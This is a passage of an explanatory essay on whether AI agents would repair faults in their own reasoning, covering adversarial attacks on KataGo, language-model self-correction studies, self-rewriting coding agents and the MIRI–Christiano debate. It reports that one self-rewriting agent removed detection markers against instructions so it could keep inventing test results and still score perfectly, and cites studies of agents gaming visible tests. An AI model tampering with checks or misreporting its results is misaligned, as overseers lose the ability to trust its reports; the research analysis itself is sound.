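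A commenter doubted that a limited agent could always extract the information in an algorithm in a form the agent can trust. Solving a problem exactly might take 2ⁿ steps, while an algorithm that the agent only partly understands approximates the solution in *n*² steps, with some unknown bias. For *n* = 50, that is about 10¹⁵ steps against 2,500. The agent may have good reason to use the fast algorithm and treat it as a possible opponent, because the extraction might take as long as solving the problem exactly.

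*Open question*, a forum post, considers whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can contain a hostile subprocess. It starts from a similar intuition, that a subprocess that predicts well only because good predictors survive must spend some computation deciding to predict well. A smaller circuit could skip that step. If this is right, an agent that stripped out unnecessary computation would also remove its hostile subprocesses. But the agent might be unable to do this because, as the post explains, the hostile part may be so scrambled with the useful part that no efficient procedure can separate them, even if a smaller, harmless circuit exists.

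### The cost of internal defences

Taylor later concluded that her argument about ideal agents probably does not hold in every case. For some problems, the most efficient agents may have hostile subprocesses and spend part of their resources on an "immune system" against them. She pictured an agent as a tree, with the main goal at the top and layers of subprocesses with narrower goals below it. A goal can become corrupted at any level.

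She thought that at least one kind of defence would be compatible with full efficiency. Hostile subprocesses that take over an agent will need defences of their own, or others will take over from them. Unless these takeovers continue forever, they end with an agent whose defences work. She compared this to cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but the cancer then fails to gather food. Any organism that lived as successfully as a whale would also have to use resources to suppress cancer, so this need does not put whales at a special disadvantage.

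This supports the view that a capable agent would maintain defences, but it does not determine how many resources they would take. One objection compares the agent to human society. Suppose the world spends 10% more on protection against its nations, each nation spends 10% more on protection against its cities, each city does the same with its inhabitants, and so on down to the parts of cells. Total spending rises by far more than 10%. In an agent with 20 levels of subprocesses, adding 10% of the original budget at each level would triple the total. If each level's 10% applied to everything below it, including the defences there, the total would be nearly seven times the original. An agent might therefore leave some hostile subprocesses in place because removing them would take too many resources, just as it might leave an ordinary fault.

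Commenters disagreed about this argument. One found it plausible that there are hostile subprocesses at every level and that a sophisticated agent accepts this because, on average, it gains as much by taking over others as it loses when others take it over. This commenter also thought that overhead that grows with the number of levels would rule out any proof that an agent is perfectly efficient, but would probably be too small to cause an unrecoverable problem in practice. Another doubted that a well-built mind would have sophisticated hostile subprocesses, and pointed out that the brain's visual system never seems to attempt a takeover.

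The visual system is a reassuring example for specialised components, but it does not search through arbitrary programs, which is supposed to be the source of the danger. Nobody in the exchange had measurements, and whether the overhead multiplies depends on a model of nested agents that its proponent was unsure about.

### Attacks on the real machine

Taylor also describes an agent whose excellent defences miss an entire class of attack. Its goal concerns only an idealised computation, a mathematical object in which every operation works as specified. Engineers run the agent on a physical computer with insecure memory. In a row hammer attack, which works on some memory chips, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, where it has no permission to write.

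The agent splits its work among subprocesses, and some of them become hostile. It develops an immune system designed to protect the idealised computation. For instance, the agent may use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which estimates quantities by random sampling and is therefore always slightly off. These sampling errors occur even in the idealised computation and could corrupt a subprocess, so the agent guards against them. But it does nothing to stop row hammer attacks, because they cannot happen in the idealised computation, where a bit changes only when an instruction changes it. A hostile subprocess could use such an attack to flip a few bits in the memory that holds the immune system and disable it.

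Learning about memory chips would not necessarily help. The mathematical object the agent cares about is the same whatever happens to the machine, so nothing has gone wrong by the agent's own standard. Taylor raises the possibility that such an agent might also want to have little effect on anything, including the physical world.

An agent whose goal is to deliver parcels to real addresses will lose parcels if its memory fails, so it has a reason to protect its memory once it has thought of attacks on it. But it may not think of them if it uses idealised descriptions of itself. A Gödel machine's axioms include a description of its hardware. If they imply that stored bits never change by themselves, the machine can correctly prove that its software is secure and still be wrong about the physical computer that runs it. *Understanding Trust* also leaves hardware out, assuming that it runs the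 software faithfully.

### Checks with the same blind spot

An agent can check its reasoning with a second program, but both may misread the same input, as with the date 03/04. The chance that two checkers both miss a fault is

P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

The second factor is the second checker's ordinary error rate if the two checkers' errors are independent. It is 1 if the second checker is an exact copy of the first and runs in the same way, and in that case the extra check adds nothing.

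Most pairs of checkers are somewhere in between. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 faults involve something that none of the agent's checkers can represent, such as a date with the month first, and that each checker independently catches 95% of the other 950.

| Checkers | Faults missed | Faults missed if all errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| 2 | 52.4 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 50.1 | 0.9 |

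The second checker is useful, but the third catches only about two more faults, and adding more checkers built the same way would never bring the total below 50. An agent that assumed the checkers failed independently would believe that about one fault remained after three checks. It would have the least reason for this confidence on inputs it had never considered.

If the reasoning that checks a repair shares a blind spot with the reasoning being repaired, searching through more candidate repairs can make the agent more likely to adopt a flawed one. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether an agent's prior can anticipate the problems in proposals optimised to look good to that prior. Suppose one candidate repair in 1,000 has a flaw that the checker cannot see and that also raises its score above every sound candidate's. The agent has about a 1% chance of adopting a flawed repair if it picks the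 highest-scoring of ten candidates, and will almost certainly adopt one if it picks from 10,000.

One way to limit this is quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random from, say, the top-scoring 1% of candidates. Suppose the agent has a source of candidates whose scores exceed their true value by no more than 1 unit on average. Even if all of that error falls on the top 1%, the agent will overestimate its choice by at most 100 units on average. But the agent needs such a source and an independent reason to believe the figure of 1 unit. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilising agent has no special reason to build successors that also quantilise, so the safeguard may disappear with the first upgrade.

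Self-checking can still be useful. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that it improves a model's reasoning if the check's errors stay within certain bounds. Those bounds are hard to establish for faults that the checker shares with the reasoning it checks.

Independence therefore has to come from a real difference between the checks, such as in their training data or method, or from evidence outside the agent. A customer's complaint on 5 March that a parcel has not arrived is evidence that does not depend on how the agent reads dates. But the complaint comes after the loss, and the agent still has to interpret it. If the agent looks up the order, reads 03/04 as 3 April again and concludes that the customer is a month early, the fault will remain.

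## What existing AI systems show

An AI system may be able to repair a fault when asked but never do so on its own, so an experiment can measure its ability to repair faults without measuring its inclination to. Other experiments show only that a fault persisted in systems that had no means of repairing themselves.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

The clearest case of a surviving fault is in KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go in 2022. KataGo learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights.

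The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo, playing without look-ahead search, passed while it was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while it could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test. But a new adversary trained against the corrected program exploited another weakness, leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often recognised the danger only one move before the capture.

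Searching further ahead gave KataGo only partial protection. Search is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The search uses the same network to evaluate positions, so it partly shares the network's blind spot.

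The adversary loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the research team studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

The ring weakness resembles fault B, which does great damage on one input in a million. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, with professionals among its users, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. KataGo has no model of its own reasoning and cannot edit its network, so it could not have repaired the fault whatever its incentive. The results therefore don't test whether an agent would repair its own faults, but they are evidence that strong pressure to win will not remove every serious fault.

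Starting in December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to repair the fault by beginning 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old adversary did steadily worse against the new networks and eventually lost all 50 games of one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of 400 games against a network trained with this defense at 4,096 visits.

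Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developer's own, which by then trained KataGo on more positions from known attacks. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the latest KataGo. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches. They then trained new adversaries to attack each defended program.

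| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% comes from the only attack that doesn't use a ring. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from recapturing.

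The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training hardly helped it. But the adversary had used less than 5% as much computing power as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach a novice to defend against ring attacks, while KataGo learned to handle the particular rings in its training but failed on others.

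In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks that exposed the program's faults took 18 times as much computing power as training it to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions in which it is weak. No later published test appears to have measured how current versions of KataGo perform against newly trained adversaries, so it is unclear whether the fault remains.

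### Language models correcting their own answers

A language model can react to its own mistakes because each word it produces can depend on everything it has written so far. But in an early study, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that a model's reasoning can get worse when the model reviews it without outside feedback. *PACE* (2026) lists this result among the known limits of self-improvement. Experiments of this kind test a model's ability to correct itself, since a prompt tells it to look for errors.

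Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, came closer to testing inclination. Each trial gives a model a question and a wrong answer. In one version, the wrong answer is at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. In the other, the same words are in the user's message. Neither version asks for a check. If the model corrects the user's error but not the identical one in its own reply, it has the knowledge to make the correction and fails to use it. Tsui measures this failure as

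blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's, but 28% of the time when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning averaged 64.5% over 2,047 questions, which ranged from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

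When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the wrong answer, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy after its own errors rose from 4.5% to 79.3%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training on polished answers, which seldom include a mistake followed by a correction. In several standard training sets, the median example has no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two sets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians are 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui trained a small model on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, nearly all on subjects other than mathematics, its blind spot on the benchmark fell by 76%.

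Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. This is the best evidence so far that AI systems can be inclined to correct themselves without being asked. It also gives Omohundro's view some support, because these models were trained partly by rewarding correct final answers. But the inclination seems to be a habit that depends on the training data. If the other models had been weighing the benefit of a right answer against the effort of checking, adding one word should not have mattered so much.

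Tsui measured the large blind spot using errors he had planted. When he took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest, so for natural errors a lack of ability may matter more than a lack of inclination.

A model can correct every wrong answer it gives without repairing the faults that produced them. If a model planning deliveries writes that 58 plus 67 is 115, notices the mistake and changes it to 125, its addition routine is still faulty, and it will make the same mistake again until somebody retrains it. Tsui's experiment measures only the correction of outputs.

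*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides the ability to self-correct into detecting an error, locating it and fixing it. In its tests, two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make deeper errors. For example, a weak model might make 60 careless slips and 40 errors from misunderstanding a problem. If it fixes half the slips and none of the misunderstandings, it corrects 30% of its errors. A stronger model might make only 10 slips and 30 errors from misunderstanding. If it fixes eight of the slips and none of the misunderstandings, it corrects only 20% of its errors. Because the comparison included so few models, this is a plausible hypothesis and not an established trend. If it is right, the faults that remain in a very capable system will be the ones it is worst at correcting.

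To repair a fault in itself, an agent also needs to know what caused its errors, and models' own explanations may not be reliable enough. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) studied how six frontier models misjudged the age of a text's author. It found that a model's explanation of an error could disagree with the same model's accuracy and confidence in separate sessions. A repair based on such an explanation might change the wrong thing.

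### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some newer systems do change themselves in a lasting way. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system (DGM) named after Schmidhuber's theoretical design. Schmidhuber's design requires proof that a change will help, whereas the DGM tests the change. It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and the Python code that gives the model its prompts, tools and working routine. The agent can rewrite any of this code, but the language model never changes.

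At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The agent analyses the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code. The new version attempts a set of benchmark tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one later.

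After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. The changes included replacing specific text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, although it had never trained on Polyglot. These results are good evidence that AI systems can make useful and lasting changes to themselves, but not that they would do so without being told to, since the researchers built the loop that prompted each agent to improve.

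The 38% score on Polyglot came from the 50 tasks that the system used to compare agents. On the full benchmark, the same agent scored 30.7%. Chance probably explains part of the difference. An agent that solves 30.7% of tasks on average will solve at least 19 out of 50 about one time in six, and a system that picks the best of many agents tends to pick one whose score was raised by luck.

A benchmark also doesn't measure how an agent handles inputs it leaves out. On SWE-bench, the strongest candidates attempted 200 tasks. If an agent had a fault that appeared on one task in a million, the chance of seeing it in 200 tasks would be about 1 in 5,000. The DGM would therefore be very unlikely to select for removing such a fault, and would be about as likely to accept a rewrite that introduced one as an otherwise identical rewrite that didn't.

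A more direct problem appeared when Zhang and colleagues used the system to repair a known fault. When given a very long text to work from, the system's language model sometimes wrote out passing results for tests it had not run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the work, explains that these false results then became part of the text the agent worked from, so it went on as if its changes had passed.

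Each new version of the agent received a score between 0 and 2 for not imitating tool output. The code inserted special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's ordinary text showed that it had done this. One agent scored 1.67 by improving its records and deleting invented results, a real but partial repair. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the markers, against explicit instructions, so the detector found nothing, and it went on inventing test results. A system that chose by score alone would have selected the second agent over the first.

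The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and say that such gaming was more common when the code was visible. So hiding the test helps, but agents can still interfere with the evidence it uses. The researchers noticed this case because the system records every change.

Later systems have higher scores and accept changes in different ways. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, from about the same time as the DGM, went from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench problems in 15 rounds, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% on a set of 60 tasks and that a more recent system scored 78.3%. These systems use different language models, so one cannot tell from the scores how much of the gain came from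 self-rewriting.

The DGM uses a fixed procedure to choose which agents to develop. *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps a similar archive but lets agents rewrite the part of their program that generates further changes. An agent can therefore repair a fault in how it repairs itself, though the benchmark still determines which versions do well. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes another successor, in which a reviewing agent evolves together with the coding agent. The reviewer might become better at finding the coding agent's mistakes, but it could also come to share them.

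Agents often game visible tests when they optimise code against them. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) examined thousands of runs with three frontier models, in which agents saw one set of tests and researchers hid another. In 73.8% of optimisations on a benchmark of graphics-chip programs, and 46.8% on a benchmark of algorithms, the score rose on the visible tests without any gain on the hidden ones. These agents were improving other programs, not themselves. The damage can last longer in an agent that rewrites itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent can store a shortcut that works only on one benchmark as a memory or skill, and reuse it in later tasks. The paper recommends separate sets of tasks for making changes, for choosing between them and for the final evaluation.

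*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found contrary evidence in a series of agents that had rewritten themselves to do better on a benchmark. It tested how often they gamed a different kind of task, writing programs for graphics chips. Over 38 test cases, later agents gamed the task less often than earlier ones, although the benchmark had never measured this. Selection by benchmark can therefore improve behaviour that the benchmark doesn't cover. However, the evidence comes from a single series of agents and a small number of cases, and the researchers could not identify which changes were responsible. It would be risky to expect the same improvement in a fault unrelated to the skills the benchmark rewards.

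### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

How easily an agent can find a fault depends on whether it makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, separate the two cases with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the average error over many attempts, and variance measures how much the attempts differ. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. Both have a mean squared error of 100. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence", so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

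"The Hot Mess of AI" tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, which were frontier reasoning models in the summer of 2025, on exam questions, programming tasks and safety tests. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance across repeated attempts. The effect was especially strong when a model spent longer on a question than it usually did on that question. Length may not be the cause, since a model that is already confused might both reason for longer and give more varied answers. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy tasks, but on hard tasks their errors were equally or less consistent.

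The study bears on both the ability and the inclination to repair, though it tests neither. An agent can often catch an error that varies between attempts by trying again. If it chooses the correct one of two answers 80% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the majority of five attempts will be correct 94% of the time. Hägele and colleagues confirm that combining several attempts makes models more consistent, but note that an agent cannot retry an action it can't undo. Repetition does not help with a consistent error, such as always reading 03/04 as 3 April.

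The findings also raise a doubt about the incentive itself. Omohundro's argument applies to an agent that pursues the same goal steadily enough to invest in its own future. An agent that becomes less consistent the longer it works may abandon a long repair halfway or undo it. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. But their method requires tasks with a clear right answer, so it can't measure how steadily a model pursues an open-ended goal. The models they tested are more than a year old, and newer ones complete much longer tasks.

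### Repairing failures that people have named

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) showed how well AI agents can repair a model when they know what is wrong with it. Agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattering agreement with the user, and compliance with prompts designed to get around safety training. They proposed training methods and data, tested them, and used the results to improve them. Public benchmarks already existed for these failures, so the agents had scores to improve. They also had to preserve the model's general abilities.

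Anthropic reports that agents running its model Claude found fixes for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on safety benchmarks that the researchers had withheld, in simulated conversations with a hostile user, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had worked on. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60 out of 100, for example, would reach 94 with the agents' method and 68 with the human researchers' method.

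The withheld benchmarks make this result stronger evidence than a rising score on a visible test. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported an agent that reduced several named failures with little human help. But both experiments test whether an agent can repair another model when asked, once people have named the failure. Many of the failures are also not reasoning faults, since a model that deceives people may be serving its own goal well.

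Agents that can address failures a benchmark measures may not be able to address failures that are hard to recognise. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when agents optimise their work to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes will mostly be the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so a large body of research could agree on a wrong conclusion. The paper argues this without measuring it, but the ten failures do not test it either, because each came with a way to detect it.

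### The missing test of unprompted repair

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI agent will look for and remove a lasting fault in itself without being asked. Tsui's experiment comes closest, but it concerns single answers. The self-rewriting agents make lasting changes, but inside a loop that instructs them to. Most of the recent studies of self-correction also prompt models to correct themselves. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), for instance, passes each answer to a critic with instructions to look for factual and logical errors.

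Such an experiment seems feasible. Researchers could give a group of agents a long task, permission to edit their own code, and a planted fault that makes them less successful, without mentioning the fault or suggesting that they improve themselves. They could compare a fault that causes a small loss on every decision with one that causes a large loss on a rare input. To separate inclination from ability, they could tell a second group about the fault and ask for a repair. If the second group succeeded and the first never tried, the first group would have lacked either the inclination to repair the fault or any sign that something was wrong. A third group, given a record of its losses but not asked to act on them, would help distinguish these explanations.

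## Whether designers can rely on self-repair

Nobody knows whether an AI agent would repair a lasting fault in itself unprompted, but designers must decide which faults to remove before they deploy a system and which to leave for it to repair. AI safety researchers disagree about how much of an AI's reasoning people must get right beforehand. Some think a system that reasons about as well as a person could take over most of that work. Others think people who don't understand how a system reasons will build in mistakes that nobody can correct later.

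### The case for leaving the work to AI systems

Christiano makes the case for delegation in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. Stable self-improvement is the problem of building an agent that is willing to modify itself and very likely to keep the same goal afterwards. He thinks researchers will probably solve this problem on the way to human-level AI, and that they could probably hand it safely to an AI of that level.

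His argument starts with an agent that wants what its designers want and estimates every quantity as well as they do. How well things would go with a given successor is one of those quantities, so the agent should judge it, and the successor's reliability, as well as a person would. Suppose a successor would gain 100 units if it is sound and lose 10,000 if it is faulty. The agent will build it only if it puts the chance of a fault below about 1%.

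Small risks could still add up over many changes. Christiano replies that an AI needs only a few changes before its abilities have grown enough to make its earlier work obsolete. Ten changes that each raise efficiency by 30% multiply it by more than 13. If each has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, there is about a 90% chance that all ten are sound, whereas a thousand such changes would almost certainly include a bad one. His argument holds only if designers can combine many small changes into a few large ones that are no riskier individually. Christiano thinks they often can, because related changes tend to fail together.

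Christiano makes an exception for design errors that conceal themselves. Most bugs make a program work worse, so somebody notices. The dangerous kind leaves the program behaving almost exactly as intended but changes what it aims for, which gives the resulting AI a reason to hide the change. Christiano thinks designers can avoid this kind of bug much more easily than bugs in general. Older versions of a system could also monitor newer ones, and he considers it unlikely that one unexpected situation would make several supervising systems fail at once. That seems too hopeful when the supervisors are versions of the same system and may fail in the same situations.

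It is also a very strong assumption that an agent estimates every quantity as well as people do, because such an agent would have no blind spots that people lack. An AI can be far better than people on average and still have such blind spots, as KataGo did when it lost at Go to an adversary that amateurs can beat. An AI like that might misjudge the successor it is considering.

Some researchers worry that designers will build in a mistaken standard of valid reasoning. If the designers leave out a pattern of reasoning that people accept, the AI may regard that pattern as an error and design successors that reject it too. Christiano is sceptical, because an AI that wants to make correct predictions will tend to accept whatever patterns lead to them. He thinks people's own rules of logic developed to fit the facts in much the same way, and that people trust their reasoning because of its record,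 without proof that it is sound. This is a good reply for faults that cause bad predictions, but it does not cover an agent that follows causal decision theory, which can predict exactly how little it will win in Newcomb's problem and still take both boxes.

### The case for understanding reasoning first

MIRI's research programme, highly reliable agent design, aimed to work out how an ideal agent should reason before anyone built a powerful one. It covered decision theory, uncertainty about mathematics, and how an agent can trust its successors. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, distinguish four arguments for it. The most modest is that the research has some value for safety whatever else people do. A stronger one is that people cannot align an advanced AI until they are less confused about reasoning and agency. MIRI compares them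 to engineers trying to send a rocket to the Moon before anyone has invented calculus. According to the other two arguments, the research would produce a precise theory, either for building at least one safe agent from the ground up or for predicting what any agent will do, regardless of its design.

In an account of MIRI's motives, Jessica Taylor distinguished the reasoning in a system that its designers understand from the reasoning they do not. The designers of the Go program AlphaGo understood how it searched through possible moves and how they trained it, but not how its neural network judged a move. What they understood still explained most of the program's success. MIRI expected this to change in systems powerful enough to alter the course of history, which would need to make good long-term plans. Since designers did not know how to program good planning, training would produce a subsystem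 that planned well for reasons nobody understood, and the subsystem's goal would be more or less random.

If MIRI was right, self-repair would make such a system more dangerous, because the subsystem would correct the errors in its planning and get better at pursuing the wrong goal. One critic doubted the first step, because a system might do something of historic importance while reasoning only about a narrow field, as AlphaGo reasoned only about Go. Soares did not claim that designers need a theory of good reasoning to build a highly capable system. He said he would worry less if they needed one, since nobody could then build such a system without understanding it.

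Rob Bensinger of MIRI said in 2018 that the institute worked on decision theory because the subject contains a cluster of confusing issues, which mark holes in the current understanding of good reasoning (quoted in Rice and Manheim). He did not expect engineers to write decision theory into an AI. He compared the situation to that of someone who doesn't know probability theory but builds a machine to reason about probabilities. The builder might succeed by trial and error, as evolution did with humans, but could not predict which designs were promising or trace a failure to its root cause. Someone who lacks a standard for good reasoning would also struggle to tell whether an agent's change to itself is a repair.

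Critics doubted that the theory would be developed, or that it would help. Rohin Shah argued that MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to build on, while Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy. Wei Dai warned that the research might speed up AI development more than it improved safety, and gave this as a reason he had stopped working on decision theory.

### Dewey's assessment in 2017

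Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI a grant. He and his colleagues spent over 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for highly reliable agent design. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he gave only about a 25% chance that the work would apply to real advanced systems. Rice and Manheim report that he also pointed out that the closest existing theories did not seem to have been useful for real AI systems.

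Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if researchers did little other alignment work, and a 10% chance once he allowed for that other work. He was about 75% confident that other research was more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. He also wanted systems to consult people more, and act more conservatively, in unfamiliar situations. He still favoured some funding for MIRI's work, partly because few others would pay for it.

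Soares replied that mistakes that look small early in a design can be very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. That choice was still a major source of security holes decades later. He added that an advanced AI with a serious flaw would most likely not work, and that the next most likely result was a misalignment obvious enough for its developers to notice.

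Dewey's figures are one funder's judgment from before the rise of large language models. He was right that designers would make advanced systems without a complete theory of reasoning, but MIRI had feared that outcome. Some groups have since adopted a form of Christiano's plan. *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe*, a report from 2024, says its warnings are relevant to anyone who uses AIs to do alignment research, and names OpenAI's Superalignment team as the most prominent example. When Anthropic's agents fixed ten failures in 2026, people had already named each failure and supplied a way to measure it, so their success does not settle the dispute.

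### Plans that have to work the first time

Another argument for theory concerns zero-shot reasoning, its proponent's term for the ability to get something right on the first attempt, however new or complicated it is, and to be justifiably confident of having done so. People usually need several attempts. Large software projects ship with serious bugs, and many rockets have exploded on the way to space.

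Suppose a plan has 20 parts that must all work. The planner thinks that each has a 99.9% chance of success, which gives the whole plan a 98% chance. But the planner has overlooked something in three of the parts, and each of those really has an 80% chance. The plan's true chance of success is then

0.999¹⁷ × 0.8³ ≈ 50%.

With 100 parts and the same proportion of oversights, it is about 3%. Rechecking the plan does not help if the planner overlooks the same things each time.

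Thinking about a plan for a long time and finding no error gives weaker assurance than proving that the plan works under stated assumptions. Intel relied on its engineers' judgment when it designed the Pentium chip, which turned out to divide some numbers wrongly. The company now uses formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a design meets its specification. A proof leaves less to check, but it is reliable only if its assumptions are true. Nobody yet has a method for checking whether an argument about a real-world plan is sound, as mathematicians can check a proof. Zero-shot reasoning would be valuable because it would provide one, though its proponent does not claim that it would give complete certainty.

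A capable agent would probably want the ability to repair its own reasoning faults, since it would help with almost any goal. But the agent would have to acquire this ability by changing itself using its existing, less reliable reasoning, and it might damage its values. A commenter objected that a bad change to a learning system usually just makes it perform worse, so designers can make a change and then evaluate it. That is sensible if they can reverse the change, but it doesn't help if the system would resist being changed back or if its first mistake does permanent harm.

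### Faults that cost people more than the agent

Even an agent that reasons well about repairs will leave a fault in place if it loses too little from the fault. Suppose a delivery agent's only goal is to earn units, which it earns for each medicine parcel that arrives on time. The agent reads every storage temperature as Celsius. When a label says to keep a medicine below 46 degrees Fahrenheit, the agent sends it in an unrefrigerated van, and the medicine arrives on time but ruined. This happens to one parcel in 10,000. For each ruined parcel, the agent loses 1 unit taking it back, and patients suffer harm equivalent to 10,000 units.

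Over a million deliveries, the agent loses 100 units and patients lose 1,000,000. A search that uses 5,000 units and removes the fault nine times in ten is then worth

to the agent: 100 × 1 × 0.9 − 5,000 = −4,910 units
to the patients, if they paid for it: 100 × 10,000 × 0.9 − 5,000 = 895,000 units.

The agent has estimated everything correctly, and by its own standards it should not carry out the search. Making it more intelligent would not change this unless the search also required far fewer resources.

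Designers could change the incentive by penalizing the agent for each ruined parcel. The search becomes worthwhile to the agent once the penalty reaches about 56 units per parcel. If designers notice only one ruined parcel in ten, they have to make the penalty about ten times as large. They also have to know about the problem, and by then they could usually repair the fault themselves. A large penalty also gives the agent a reason to hide ruined parcels. Similarly, one self-rewriting coding agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that exposed its invented test results.

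An agent that wanted whatever its overseer wanted, as in Christiano's argument about a basin of attraction, would count the patients' losses as its own, so it would have a strong reason to search as soon as it learned of them. This asymmetry is therefore a problem mainly for agents whose goals leave out some of what people care about.

### Harm that comes before any repair

The other asymmetry affects agents with good goals too. Fault B causes a loss of 1,000,000 units on one input in a million. Over ten million decisions, this will happen about ten times, so an agent that repairs the fault after the first loss prevents about nine of the ten. That is a good result for ordinary losses. But if the fault makes the agent erase the only copy of a hospital's records, a repair after the first loss comes too late to save them.

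Unless the agent foresees the trigger or makes a general allowance for unknown ones, it has no incentive to repair the fault until the event that the repair should have prevented. Copying the agent also makes that event likely to happen sooner. One agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day meets fault B's trigger about once in 1,000 days, but 1,000 copies have a 63% chance of meeting it on their first day. After one copy fails, the designers can repair the others but cannot restore the records.

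The partial answer in Christiano's essay is that bugs are not catastrophic until AI systems do most of the work of designing AI. That may be true of errors in how a system designs its successors, but a fault in an agent with access to hospital records can do permanent harm even if AI systems do little design work. The danger therefore also depends on what people allow the agent to control.

### Inputs that an AI in fact meets

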